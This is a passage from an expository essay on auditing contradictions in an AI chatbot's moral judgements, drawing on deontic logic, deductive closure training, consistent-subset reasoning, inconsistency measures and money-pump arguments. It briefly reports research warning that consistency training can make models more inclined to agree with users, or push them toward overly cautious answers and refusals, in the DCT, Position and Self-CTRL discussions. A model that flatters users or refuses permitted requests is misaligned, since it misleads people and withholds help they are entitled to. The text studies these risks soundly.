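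The derivation of J4 avoids explosion because it starts from J2 and J3, which are consistent with each other. An auditor can always do this by closing consistent parts of the answers separately and comparing the results.

Another option is to choose rules of inference under which a contradiction does not imply every claim. In Alglave and Cousot's framework, the rules may support a claim, its negation, both or neither. With suitable rules, the closure of J1, J2 and J3 would mark "the older patient ought to get less care because of his age" as both supported and refuted, and would add nothing about unrelated matters. However, such rules cannot include both steps of the derivation above. Without the second step, the auditor would lose some ordinary reasoning, including the inference that a clinic must phone a patient if it must phone or email and may not email.

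### Deductive Closure Training

Researchers have also used closure to train language models. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, started from the observation that ordinary training makes a model more likely to state what is in its training text but not necessarily what follows from it. Their method, DCT, has the model work out some of the consequences and then trains it on them:

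1. Start with a seed statement, which may come from a trusted source or from the model itself.
2. Ask the model to write statements that the seed implies and statements that contradict it.
3. Ask the model how probable it is that each statement, including the seed, is true.
4. Consider the ways of labelling the statements true or false. A labelling is consistent if a true seed comes with true implications and false contradictions. Among the consistent labellings, choose the one with the highest product of probabilities.
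5. Train the model further on the statements labelled true.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the seed "country music originated in the United Kingdom", 0.2 to an implication of it, and 0.9 to the contradicting statement that country music originated in the United States. If the seed is true, the only consistent labelling scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the seed is false, the best labelling scores 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. DCT therefore labels the seed false, although the seed's own probability was above 0.5.

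Akyürek and colleagues tested DCT on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things, accuracy rose from 71.7 per cent with ordinary prompting to 83.5 per cent after DCT, using only seeds that the model had written. Without the consistency step, accuracy was 77.5 per cent. Training on the model's own seeds alone gave 80.0 per cent, with a wide margin of error, so the derived statements may account for only a small part of the gain.

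A separate test used 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". DCT reduced the share of pairs in which the model called both claims true from 34.4 to 19.2 per cent. It also helped with reversed questions. After training on sentences that named a celebrity's parent, the model could name the parent's child 2.2 per cent of the time with ordinary training and 48.3 per cent with DCT. On another kind of reversal, from a description to the person it fits, accuracy in the direction absent from training rose only from 3.0 to 15.7 per cent.

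These experiments concerned facts and went only one layer deep. Each consistency check links the seed to only one generated statement, so it can miss a conflict that needs several premises, such as the one between J1, J2 and J3.

Extending the method to norms could also train a chatbot to reject a judgement merely because it held that judgement least firmly. Suppose a chatbot gave J1 a probability of 0.9, J2 0.8 and J3 0.6, and the check covered all three. The most probable consistent labelling would reject J3, with a score of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288. Training would then teach the chatbot that the policy does not disadvantage the older patient because of his age. With facts, researchers can check the result against the world, but Akyürek and colleagues warn that even then the method could train a model to state false but logically consistent claims.

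### Later work

Work since then has mostly stayed with facts and general reasoning. *DeduCE* (2025) uses the closure of a problem's premises to evaluate the steps in a model's reasoning. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tests models' factual answers with five sets of tasks covering implication, transitivity, negation and two forms of mutual exclusivity.

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), whose senior author also worked on DCT, treat DCT as one case of a general method that rewards a model for how well several of its answers fit together. They list normative consistency among the relations that such a reward could measure, but none of their eight case studies derives consequences from moral judgements. They do not argue for perfect consistency, and they warn that a model could learn to avoid contradictions by giving overly cautious answers. They also cite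 evidence that consistency training can make some experimental models more inclined to agree with the user.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) comes closer to norms. It trains a model so that its stated rules predict what it does. In one example, the model's stated rule fails to predict that it will comply with a request. Training can remove the mismatch by making the model refuse or by relaxing the rule to allow the request, and both outcomes score well for consistency.

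## Consistent subsets: what can be kept when the answers conflict

An auditor who finds a contradiction in a chatbot's answers still has to say which answers people can rely on. The classical closure of the whole set doesn't help, because a contradiction entails every statement (explosion), but a consistent subset still has an ordinary closure. In *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, Rescher and Manor (1970) developed a general method for reasoning from such subsets and applied it to, among other things, a set of reports that contradict each other.

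A maximal consistent subset of a set is a consistent subset that adding any other member of the set would make inconsistent.

Suppose the chatbot from the ventilator case has also answered three questions about other parts of hospital work. J4 now stands for the first of these answers instead of the derived judgement about the older patient, which the chatbot never gave.

- J1: No patient may get less care because of age.
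- J2: The last ventilator ought to go to the patient with more years of life to gain.
- J3: Giving it to the younger patient on that ground is giving the older one less care because of age.
- J4: A doctor may never lie to a patient.
- J5: A doctor may tell a dying patient with dementia a comforting lie.
- J6: Surgery needs the patient's consent.

The set contains two minimal inconsistent subsets. The first is {J1, J2, J3}, assuming as before that there is one ventilator for two patients and that obligations do not conflict. The second is {J4, J5}. J5 permits a certain lie, which means there is no obligation to refrain from it, but J4 imposes that obligation. This contradiction doesn't depend on any disputed principle of deontic logic. A test that only checks whether anyone could obey all the rules would miss it, because a doctor who never lies obeys J4 and never uses the permission in J5.

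To get a consistent subset, the auditor has to leave out one of J1, J2 and J3 and one of J4 and J5. There are 3 × 2 = 6 ways to do this, and each leaves four judgements:

| Kept | Left out | Advice on the ventilator | Advice on the comforting lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1, J2, J4, J6 | J3, J5 | Give it to the younger patient, which is not age discrimination | Forbidden |
| J1, J2, J5, J6 | J3, J4 | Give it to the younger patient, which is not age discrimination | Allowed |
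| J1, J3, J4, J6 | J2, J5 | Do not use years to gain as the ground | Forbidden |
| J1, J3, J5, J6 | J2, J4 | Do not use years to gain as the ground | Allowed |
| J2, J3, J4, J6 | J1, J5 | Give it to the younger patient, although this is age discrimination | Forbidden |
| J2, J3, J5, J6 | J1, J4 | Give it to the younger patient, although this is age discrimination | Allowed |

### Cautious and bold conclusions

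Rescher and Manor define two kinds of conclusion. A cautious conclusion follows from every maximal consistent subset, and a bold one follows from at least one of them. (Their own terms are "inevitable" and "weak" consequences.)

Of the six judgements, only J6 appears in every subset. J6 and anything that follows from it, such as the judgement that heart surgery needs consent, are therefore cautious conclusions. All six judgements are bold conclusions, because each appears in at least one subset.

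Some cautious conclusions do not come from J6. Every subset contains at least two of J1, J2 and J3, so "J1 or J2 holds" follows from each subset, though from different premises. Batens (2003), in *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations*, separates these conclusions from what he calls free consequences, which follow from the members that all the subsets share. He pictures each statement as one person's contribution to a meeting. Everyone can accept a free consequence for the same reason, while all the camps accept the other cautious conclusions but may have different reasons for them. In an audit, the free consequences are safer to pass on, because they still hold if someone later settles the dispute by rejecting one side.

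Neither kind of conclusion summarises the chatbot's advice well. Rescher and Manor consider the bold conclusions too broad, since they can contradict each other, as J4 and J5 do. They consider the cautious conclusions too narrow, and from these the hospital would learn that surgery needs consent but almost nothing about ventilators or lying.

However, even the bold conclusions do not include every claim, because no subset contains both J4 and J5, which together would imply anything. Batens points out that the method keeps all the rules of classical logic and restricts only which premises one may use together. So if the clinic must phone or email a patient and may not email, it can still infer that it must phone, as long as both premises belong to the same subset.

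### Why a repair must break every conflict

A repair is a set of judgements whose removal makes the rest consistent. The second column of the table gives one repair per row. The smallest repairs contain two of the six judgements, because the two conflicts have no judgement in common.

Every repair must remove at least one member of each minimal inconsistent set, because otherwise the remaining judgements would still contain a contradiction. Removing at least one member of each is also enough to restore consistency, because every finite inconsistent set contains a minimal inconsistent set. Hunter and Konieczny (2008), in *Measuring Inconsistency through Minimal Inconsistent Sets*, trace this result to Reiter (1987). Computer scientists use the term "hitting set" for a set that contains at least one member of every set in a collection, so the judgements that a repair removes form a hitting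 set for the minimal inconsistent sets.

A repair is minimal if putting back any one of the removed judgements would restore a contradiction. Minimal repairs can remove different numbers of judgements. Suppose the chatbot also says that a doctor may tell a frightened child a comforting lie before an operation, and call this J7. J4 now conflicts with J5 and, separately, with J7. The auditor can resolve both conflicts by removing only J4 or by removing both J5 and J7, and either repair is minimal.

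Preferring the largest consistent subsets, and so the smallest repair, makes the result depend on which questions the auditor asks. Batens defines a version of the cautious conclusions that considers only these subsets. With the original six judgements, the restriction makes no difference, because every subset has four members. Once J7 is added, in answer to a question about another exception, the largest subsets all leave out J4, and the permission to tell comforting lies becomes a cautious conclusion. If the auditor counts repeated answers separately, asking some questions more often than others can also change which norms are kept.

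Batens gives an extreme case of the same problem. If 98 people at a meeting each contradict everyone else and the other two agree with each other, those two form the largest consistent group and determine the outcome.

A minimal repair is easy to explain because each judgement it removes belongs to some minimal inconsistent set whose other members all stay. Otherwise, the auditor could put that judgement back. An auditor who removes J3 and J5 can report that J3 conflicts with J1 and J2, that J5 conflicts with J4, and that J1, J2 and J4 all remain. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (Russo, Mazzotta and colleagues, 2026) uses such conflicts as certificates. It describes a program that works out cause and effect from statistical tests that may contradict each other, and that identifies the conflict responsible for each test result it discards. A user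 who disagrees can insist on keeping a discarded result, and the program then looks for a new repair. A hospital could likewise insist on keeping J1 and see which other judgements must be removed.

### Constrained input/output logic

Each of J1 to J6 is either in or out of a given subset in the table, whatever the situation. But a rule like J2 matters only when ventilators run short, so there is no reason to discard it or any other judgement on an ordinary day. In Makinson and van der Torre's constrained input/output logic, norms are removed only for the situation at hand. A norm is again a pair (a, x), meaning that x ought to be the case in situation a.

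Steen sets out the procedure with three ingredients: a set of norms N, a set of facts A, and a set of constraints C that the resulting obligations must not contradict. It has three steps:

1. Find every maximal part of N whose output, given A, is consistent with C. Together these parts form the "maxfamily".
2. Calculate the output of each part. The results form the "outfamily".
3. Combine the outputs. The cautious option keeps only the obligations that all the outputs share (their intersection). The bold option keeps every obligation that appears in at least one output (their union).

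In the ventilator case, J2 is again the norm (c, g), where c is the shortage and g is giving the ventilator to the younger patient for her extra years. J1 is (⊤, ¬d), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds and d is giving a patient less care because of age. J6 is (s, k), where s means that surgery is planned and k means that the patient consents. J3 is a classification rather than a norm, so it goes into the constraints as g → d.

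Suppose that A contains c and s. All three norms then apply and together require g, ¬d and k, which contradicts the constraint. Removing either J1 or J2 resolves the conflict, so the maxfamily consists of {J1, J6} and {J2, J6}. The first set requires ¬d and k, and the second requires g and k. The cautious output includes the duty to obtain consent but no definite advice about the ventilator. The bold output includes g, ¬d and k, which nobody could carry out together. If the hospital has a second ventilator, c is not among the facts, so J2 requires nothing and all the norms can be kept.

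This treatment always keeps J3, because the procedure removes only norms. It therefore rules out keeping J1 and J2 and denying that the policy discriminates, an option that two of the six subsets in the table include. For this reason, an auditor should run the procedure again without any bridge premise that somebody might reject.

The procedure gives a sensible answer to Chisholm's puzzle about Jones, who ought to help his neighbours but stays at home. Steen treats Jones's staying at home as both the fact and the constraint. The duty to help is inconsistent with that constraint, so the procedure drops it. It keeps the two conditional norms, that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming if he goes and ought not to tell them if he doesn't. Since he stays at home, the output is that he ought not to tell them he is coming.

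However, the output omits the duty to help, even though Jones has just broken it. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, recalls an old objection to such methods: if an obligation disappears when someone violates it, a program that checks compliance cannot represent the violation. An auditor can avoid this problem by keeping the original list of norms alongside the output and using the output only as advice on what to do now.

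### Moral conflict as default reasoning

Maximal consistent subsets also connect the debate about moral dilemmas with research on everyday reasoning. Van Fraassen wanted a deontic logic that allows dilemmas, but he only sketched one. The philosopher John Horty later suggested that default logic could supply the methods van Fraassen was looking for.

A default is a rule, such as "birds fly", that one may apply unless doing so leads to a contradiction. When defaults conflict, applying different ones leads to different stable sets of conclusions, called extensions. Someone who knows only that Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not can reach either conclusion about a Quaker Republican. J1 and J2 work the same way if the hospital treats each as a duty that holds by default and accepts J3. One extension contains the duty not to give the older patient less care because of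 his age, and the other contains the duty to give the younger one the ventilator.

*Reasons as Defaults*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Horty's book of that name, describes two ways to derive duties from extensions. The first corresponds to the bold conclusions and counts something as a duty if at least one extension supports it, so duties can conflict. The second corresponds to the cautious conclusions and counts something as a duty only if it follows from every extension. The two express different views of what a dilemma is. On the bold reading, the hospital has two conflicting duties and will fail in one of them. On the cautious reading, it has a duty to satisfy one or the other and does nothing wrong by choosing either.

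Makinson and van der Torre report that the correspondence is exact for a version of input/output logic that reuses its outputs as inputs and includes the facts in its outputs. If one reads each norm as a default of the simplest kind, the extensions are the largest outputs in the outfamily, meaning those that no other output in it contains.

### Three ways to measure the inconsistency

A report that a set is inconsistent doesn't distinguish between one awkward conflict and a hundred. Computer scientists have proposed many measures that do. Three simple ones give these results for the six judgements:

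- The number of minimal inconsistent sets is 2.
- The largest consistent share is 4 out of 6, or about 67 per cent.
- The blame share is 1/3 for each of J1, J2 and J3, 1/2 for each of J4 and J5, and 0 for J6.

Hunter and Konieczny define the blame share. For a judgement α in a set K, it is

Σ 1/|M|

where the sum runs over all the minimal inconsistent sets M of K that contain α, and |M| is the number of members of M. A judgement in one conflict of two and another of three would get 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. An answer that contradicts itself gets 1, because it is a minimal inconsistent set with a single member.

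A simpler way to assign blame would be to remove each judgement in turn and count the conflicts that disappear. Removing any one of J1 to J5 makes one conflict disappear, so the counts would add up to five, although the set has only two conflicts. The blame shares avoid this double counting, since 3 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 2. In *Decomposing Inconsistencies*, Straßer, Raddaoui and Jabbour (2025) study which measures for single statements add up to a measure for the whole set in this way.

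Hunter and Konieczny show that the shares are an instance of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. If the auditor adds the six judgements one at a time in random order and assigns each conflict to the judgement that completes it, J1, J2 and J3 are equally likely to be the last of the three added. On average, each therefore gets a third of that conflict.

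The next table applies the measures to some other sets, including the clinic rota and the leave comparisons.

| Set | Minimal inconsistent sets | Largest consistent share | Blame shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six hospital judgements | 2 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 1/3, 1/2 or 0 |
| The clinic rota | 1 | 5 of 6 (83%) | 1/6 each |
| The leave comparisons | 1 | 99 of 100 (99%) | 1/100 each |
| One answer that contradicts each of ten others | 10 | 10 of 11 (91%) | 5 for the one, 1/2 for each of the ten |
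| Ten separate pairs of contradictory answers | 10 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 1/2 each |

The number of minimal inconsistent sets does not show how the sets overlap. It is 10 in both of the last two rows, but in the first of these the system could resolve every conflict by withdrawing one answer, while in the second it must withdraw ten. A direct contradiction between two answers also counts the same as a conflict that appears only when 100 answers are combined.

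The largest consistent share reflects the overlap, but it also depends on how many answers in the set conflict with nothing. If the chatbot gave another 94 such answers, the share for the hospital judgements would rise from 67 to 98 per cent, although the advice on ventilators and lying would be just as contradictory. An operator could therefore raise the score by adding easy questions to the audit. One remedy is to report how many answers belong to at least one conflict, which is five here and would still be five with the extra answers included.

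The blame share identifies the answer that contradicts ten others, but it can't show that this answer is wrong. A chatbot that forbids all lying and then allows ten different comforting lies may have the right principle and apply it badly ten times. A share of zero doesn't mean that a judgement is correct, either. J6 is the only one of the six with a share of zero, and as stated it is probably false, because surgeons operate on unconscious patients in emergencies without waiting for consent. Its share is zero only because nobody asked the chatbot about such an emergency.

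The blame share also makes conflicts among many judgements look less serious. Hunter and Konieczny justify this with the example of someone who believes that one of a million lottery tickets will win, and believes of each ticket that it will lose. These beliefs are inconsistent, but intuitively they barely conflict. This justification is good when each belief is very probably true. It is weaker for advice, because an employer who follows 99 of the 100 leave comparisons still has to decide one request in a way the system advised against. The low blame shares do correctly indicate that there is little evidence against any single comparison.

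### One judgement or two

All these results depend on how the auditor divides the chatbot's replies into judgements. Suppose that J5 and J6 come from one reply: "A doctor may tell a dying patient with dementia a comforting lie, but surgery needs the patient's consent." If the auditor records this as a single judgement, the advice is the same but the set has five members. There are still six maximal consistent subsets, but each now has three members, and the three that keep J4 must leave out the whole reply. The duty to obtain consent is therefore no longer in every subset, so it stops being a cautious conclusion. The largest consistent share falls from 67 to 60 per cent, and the statement about consent is assigned half the blame for a conflict about lying.

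Batens gives a formal example of the same effect and concludes that the method suits cases where each premise has a different source. Hunter and Konieczny defend the dependence on wording for some purposes. For example, two things a customer wants from a new computer system normally count as two requirements, but they count as one if the customer insists on having both or neither. The parts of a chatbot's reply rarely have to be accepted together like this. The user who read the sentence about lying and consent could follow either half without the other, so an auditor should normally record two judgements.

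Splitting a norm can also give a worse result. Makinson and van der Torre discuss the cottage that should have neither a fence nor a dog but, if it has a dog, must have both a fence and a warning sign. When there is a dog, their procedure drops the norm against fences and dogs and requires a fence and a sign, as most people would expect. If we split that norm into "no fence" and "no dog", the procedure drops only "no dog". "No fence" then conflicts with the norm that requires a fence, and the cautious output neither requires nor forbids one.

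In a variant with no rule about fences for dog owners, leaving the norm whole gives the worse result, because when there is a dog, the calculation drops the entire norm, including its ban on fences. Makinson and van der Torre consider splitting every norm into its smallest parts before the calculation, but comment that this "looks suspiciously like hacking".

J4 raises the same difficulty. Giving it up because of J5 also means giving up the ban on lying to every other patient, which is consistent with J5. Splitting J4 into a ban on comforting lies to dying patients with dementia and a ban on all other lies would confine the conflict to the first part. But someone who thinks doctors must never lie, because patients could not otherwise trust them, would say that the split misrepresents one principle as two.

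Batens proposes strengthening the conclusions rather than splitting the premises. If one person at a meeting says "p and q", and others dispute p but nobody disputes q, it seems reasonable to infer that everyone accepts q. His extended method would recover the duty of consent from the combined reply. The inference is less secure for a chatbot, because people at a meeting are expected to object to what they reject, while a chatbot answers only the questions that users ask. The absence of an answer against q is therefore weak evidence that the system accepts it.

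### Too many subsets

If the conflicts in a set share no judgements, the number of maximal consistent subsets is the product of the conflicts' sizes. Ten conflicts of three judgements and ten of two give 3¹⁰ × 2¹⁰, or 60,466,176 subsets, from only 50 judgements. Nobody could read them all, and the cautious conclusions would include little about the disputed topics.

An auditor can avoid most of this work by reporting the 20 conflicts separately. The judgements that belong to none of these conflicts are the ones in every subset, so the auditor can find them without listing the subsets. A solver can also look for one smallest repair without listing the others. Reporting conflicts separately helps only while there are few of them. Russo and colleagues note that the number of minimal inconsistent sets can also grow exponentially, and finding them in real answers is a separate problem.

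The constrained version of input/output logic is also harder to compute than the unconstrained one. Steen cites proofs that place it one level higher in the standard classification of hard problems. Roughly, even if a computer could answer every question of consistency instantly, finding the right subsets of norms would still be hard. His program rio handles both versions, but he applies it to small examples, which do not show how well it would work with thousands of accumulated answers.

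### Ranking the norms

Rescher and Manor seek conclusions between the cautious and the bold ones by preferring some maximal consistent subsets to others and accepting what follows from all the preferred ones. *Inconsistency management and prioritized syntax-based entailment* (Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues, 1993) studies several ways to rank the subsets. One of them, the lexicographic ranking, compares subsets on the most important judgements first and uses less important ones only to break ties.

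This can produce a single answer, but that answer depends mostly on the ranking. Suppose one auditor puts J1 and J4 first, J3 and J6 second, and J2 and J5 last. The preferred subset is {J1, J3, J4, J6}, which forbids both the years-gained policy and the comforting lie. If another auditor reverses the first and last levels, the preferred subset is {J2, J3, J5, J6}, which requires the policy and allows the lie. The two auditors applied the same method to the same answers but agree only on consent and the classification in J3. The first auditor ranked fairness and honesty above benefit and comfort, which is a moral position and not a finding about the chatbot.

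Ranking more specific rules above general ones might seem neutral. Parent discusses an example from Horty in which etiquette forbids eating with one's fingers but requires it for asparagus. The asparagus rule applies to a narrower situation, so it overrides the general one. By the same reasoning, J5 would be an exception to J4, and many people would accept that.

It is harder to accept in the ventilator case. On Parent's definition, one obligation overrides another if three conditions hold: nobody could fulfil both, the first applies in a more specific situation, and that situation is compatible with obeying the second. (The last condition excludes cases like "do not kill, but if you kill, do it gently", where the second rule applies only after a breach of the first.) Given J3, J2 meets all three conditions with respect to J1, so the hospital would have to set aside its rule against age discrimination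 as soon as ventilators ran short. But a defender of J1 can reply that shortages are the main reason for the rule, since hospitals with enough ventilators have little reason to discriminate. Whether a specific norm is an exception to a general norm or a violation of it depends on the general norm's purpose, which cannot be determined from the norm's form.

A ranking could instead reflect how strongly the evidence supports each item. Russo and colleagues give each test result a weight based on its statistical strength, then look for a way to make the results consistent by removing the least total weight. They illustrate the risk of simpler methods with simulated data on education, race, occupation and income, where they know which results are true. An earlier method, which drops the weakest results until the rest are consistent, kept nine of 14 results. Seven of the nine were true, but the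 two false ones were the strongest, and the method had discarded two true results. Removing the least total weight generally kept more true results on standard benchmarks, though it does not guarantee that the results it keeps are true.

For a chatbot's norms, the closest substitute for statistical strength is how often the system repeats a judgement across samples and rewordings. An auditor can use this frequency to predict which judgement the system would abandon if someone pointed out the conflict. It does not show which judgement the system ought to abandon, because that is a moral question.

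## Whether the whole set must be consistent

Finding a contradiction among an AI system's answers doesn't show that the system ought to have avoided it. A system that answers thousands of questions a day will probably contradict itself somewhere, as most thoughtful people do. Most arguments for demanding joint consistency support something narrower than consistency across everything the system says.

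### Advice that nobody could follow

The simplest argument for consistency is that people ask for advice in order to act on it. If a system's judgements are inconsistent, there is some case in which a person can't follow one without going against another. The advice fails in that case, so the judgements ought to be consistent.

The ventilator case fits this argument well, because a hospital that accepts J1, J2 and J3 has to break J1 or J2 no matter which patient gets the ventilator. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) defends a similar but general account of coherence, on which a set of attitudes is coherent, roughly, if it is logically possible for all of them to fit the world at the same time.

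However, not every inconsistency makes advice impossible to follow. "A doctor may never lie" contradicts "a doctor may tell a dying patient with dementia a comforting lie", but a doctor who never lies complies with both. Inconsistent advice also does harm only if the case arises and one person relies on all the conflicting answers. An employer who has received only 60 of the 100 comparisons about compassionate leave can follow all 60. And if real moral dilemmas exist, correct advice will sometimes be impossible to follow in full. The argument therefore supports consistency among answers that somebody will act on together, but gives little reason to require it among answers that reach unconnected people.

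### Treating like cases alike

Moral supervenience is the principle that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If one nurse may swap a shift and another may not, something else about their situations must be different. So if a system gives opposite verdicts on two cases that match in every relevant respect, at least one verdict is wrong.

No two real cases match in every respect, though, and deciding which differences are relevant is itself a moral question. Someone who thinks age matters in rationing will not accept that a 40-year-old and an 80-year-old are like cases. Some situations also permit more than one choice. A rescuer who saves the swimmer on the left one day and the swimmer on the right the next has not contradicted herself if either choice was permitted both times.

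Supervenience also doesn't help with the ventilator conflict, because J1, J2 and J3 clash over a single case. It supports comparing matched pairs of cases, which is a useful check but a much weaker requirement than joint consistency.

### Trust

Ajayi and colleagues argue that trusting an agent requires confidence that its values are coherent and fall within a range acceptable in a pluralistic society. If its values are not coherent, a good choice in one situation is no evidence that it will choose well in the next. They conclude that coherent values are probably necessary for an agent to act safely in situations unlike those in its training.

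This argument conflates inconsistency with unpredictability. A chatbot that gives J1, J2 and J3 every time anyone asks is inconsistent but completely predictable. In the experiments by Ajayi and colleagues, a simple statistical model could often predict the choices of language models that did badly on their test of coherence. Conversely, an agent with consistent but very detailed rules might surprise everyone. Trust mainly requires that understandable changes in a case have understandable effects on the verdict. Trust can also be limited to a subject. People rely on a colleague's judgement about budgets even if they know her views on religion are inconsistent.

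### Alignment to any target

Alignment means making an AI system adhere to human norms, values or intentions. Libert and colleagues argue that it requires coherence whichever norms or values one chooses. An alignment target specifies a policy that maps situations to verdicts and treats only some features of a situation as relevant. A system adheres to the target only if its verdicts stay the same when nothing relevant changes and change when something decisive does. A system whose verdicts depend on punctuation or phrasing therefore fails under any reasonable target. Libert and colleagues call this kind of coherence a floor, meaning that a system must have it before anyone can sensibly ask whether it follows the right norms.

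The argument is convincing for coherence in this sense, but joint consistency is a stronger requirement. A chatbot that reliably gives J1, J2 and J3 responds to the subject of each question and ignores the wording, but its verdicts contradict each other. To extend the argument to joint consistency, one must also assume that the target is consistent. A target that combines the wishes of several groups may not be, and Libert and colleagues cite well-known results on the limits of combining many people's values into one ordering.

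Some targets do not require firm verdicts. Under distributional pluralism, for example, a system's answers should vary in the same proportions as opinions in a population. Such a system is designed to answer contested questions both ways, so it would fail one of the minimum conditions set by Libert and colleagues, that verdicts should not be close to a coin toss.

They also warn that training models to meet the floor could push them towards rigid rules with explicit exceptions and make them less sensitive to context. For now, they recommend using the floor as a check during evaluation and not as a training reward.

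### Money pumps

An agent with inconsistent preferences can also lose money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a professor in 1955 with three possible contracts:

- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the better title outweighs a small difference in pay. But she prefers C to A, because C pays much more. She starts with A, and the dean charges her $20 to swap it for C. She then pays $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

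If she knows about all the offers in advance, she can escape by reasoning backwards. She would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would mean ending up with A at a cost of $60. She prefers to keep C, so she stops after the first swap.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to let her keep A and end the matter. If she refuses, he offers B in exchange for A, free of charge. If she refuses that, he offers C in exchange for A. If she refuses everything, she keeps A for nothing. But she would accept the last offer, because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with C, so she would accept it and take B. This means that at the start she is choosing between B and paying $20 for A. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, her foresight leads her to pay for a contract she could have kept for free.

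A purchasing agent with such preferences could lose its owner's money in the same way. Ajayi and colleagues describe a similar cycle, in which a model prefers A to B and an improved version of A to the original, but prefers B to the improved version. A chatbot that only gives advice makes no trades, so nobody can use such a cycle to take money from it directly. Its users still have a problem, because whichever of the three contracts they choose, the chatbot would recommend another.

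### Thornley's reply

Some writers on AI safety draw a much stronger conclusion from such arguments. They hold that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, which means ranking every option by the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They often cite "coherence theorems" as proof. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined these theorems and found that none of them proves this claim.

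The best-known theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, states that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It does not show that an agent that violates the axioms can be exploited. The complete class theorem rules out policies that do worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes two of the axioms. Dutch book arguments show that certain agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only degrees of belief.

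Thornley's main target is the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent, for any two options, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. He describes another possibility, which he calls a preferential gap. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and her lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg.

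There is a money pump for gaps too. She might swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. But her preferences do not force her to accept both swaps, and she can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can predict its own later choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a formal version of this reply and concludes that rational agents need not maximise expected utility.

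Gustafsson assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still open. Thornley's policy violates this assumption because it depends on what the agent turned down earlier. A critic can also say that, after the first swap, an agent with the policy behaves exactly as if it preferred the album to the egg minus a dollar. Gaps may also cause problems when choices involve risk. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, over a rich enough range of options, an agent with gaps must give up one of two plausible principles about such choices.

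A chatbot with no view on which of two patients should get priority has a preferential gap, which makes its set of judgements incomplete but not contradictory. Refusing to answer would also leave the set incomplete. Thornley's reply therefore defeats the demand that a system rank everything, but it doesn't show that cycles are harmless. Gustafsson's revised argument uses only comparisons in which the professor has a definite preference, so it works against her without assuming that her preferences are complete.

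*Absolutist AI* (2023) considers whether advanced AI systems would learn to abandon absolute prohibitions, such as "a doctor may never lie", to avoid exploitation. It argues that this prediction assumes the systems are trained only on the value of outcomes, which would not be true of a system trained to obey prohibitions.

Gaps also complicate the tests. If a model cannot compare A and B but has to choose, it might pick A over B and B over an improved A, which would look like a cycle. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects to forced choices in alignment data because forcing a fully rational agent to rank options it cannot compare can make it look less than rational.

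### The preface and the lottery

The best-known argument against requiring joint consistency starts by admitting that some of one's own judgements are probably wrong. Suppose a careful adviser has made 1,000 independent judgements and is 99 per cent confident in each. The probability that all are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and she should expect about ten to be wrong. She therefore ought to believe that at least one is wrong, but if she adds that belief to the original 1,000, she accepts 1,001 statements that cannot all be true.

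This is the preface paradox. Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, recalls noticing it as a graduate student. A textbook writer had acknowledged in the preface to a mathematics book that errors surely remained, although he presumably believed every statement in the book. Makinson concluded in 1965 that it can be rational to hold beliefs that one knows to be incompatible. Many chatbots carry a similar notice that they can make mistakes.

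The adviser could restore consistency in three ways, but each has a serious drawback. She could stop admitting that she makes mistakes, but that would be overconfident. She could withdraw judgements, but she could keep at most 68 of the 1,000 if she wanted an even chance that all those left were correct. Or she could recheck everything, but she would need to be about 99.93 per cent confident in each judgement to have an even chance that all 1,000 were correct.

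The earlier example of a million lottery tickets is a version of Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, first published in 1961. The paradox reaches a similar result without any human error. If a probability of 0.999999 is enough to accept that ticket 1 will lose, it is enough to accept the same of every other ticket, although one ticket will win. Kyburg blamed the rule that anyone who accepts two statements must also accept their conjunction.

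The paradoxes are a reason to tolerate only some contradictions. In the preface case, the contradiction arises only if the set includes the general admission of error. The 1,000 judgements can be consistent with each other even if ten are wrong. An auditor can therefore leave out the notice that the chatbot makes mistakes and test the other answers for consistency.

The paradoxes also depend on a large number of judgements. Makinson uses the rule that a conjunction's probability of being false is at most the sum of its members' probabilities of being false. The conjunction of an inconsistent set is certainly false, so its members' probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. If each judgement has a 1 per cent chance of being false, the set must contain at least 100 judgements. The 100 comparisons about leave are just enough, if the adviser is sure that exactly one is wrong. J1,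 J2 and J3 are far too few, because the average probability of three jointly inconsistent judgements cannot exceed two-thirds. Anyone who uses the preface paradox to defend the ventilator answers must therefore admit that the answers deserve much less confidence than their wording suggests.

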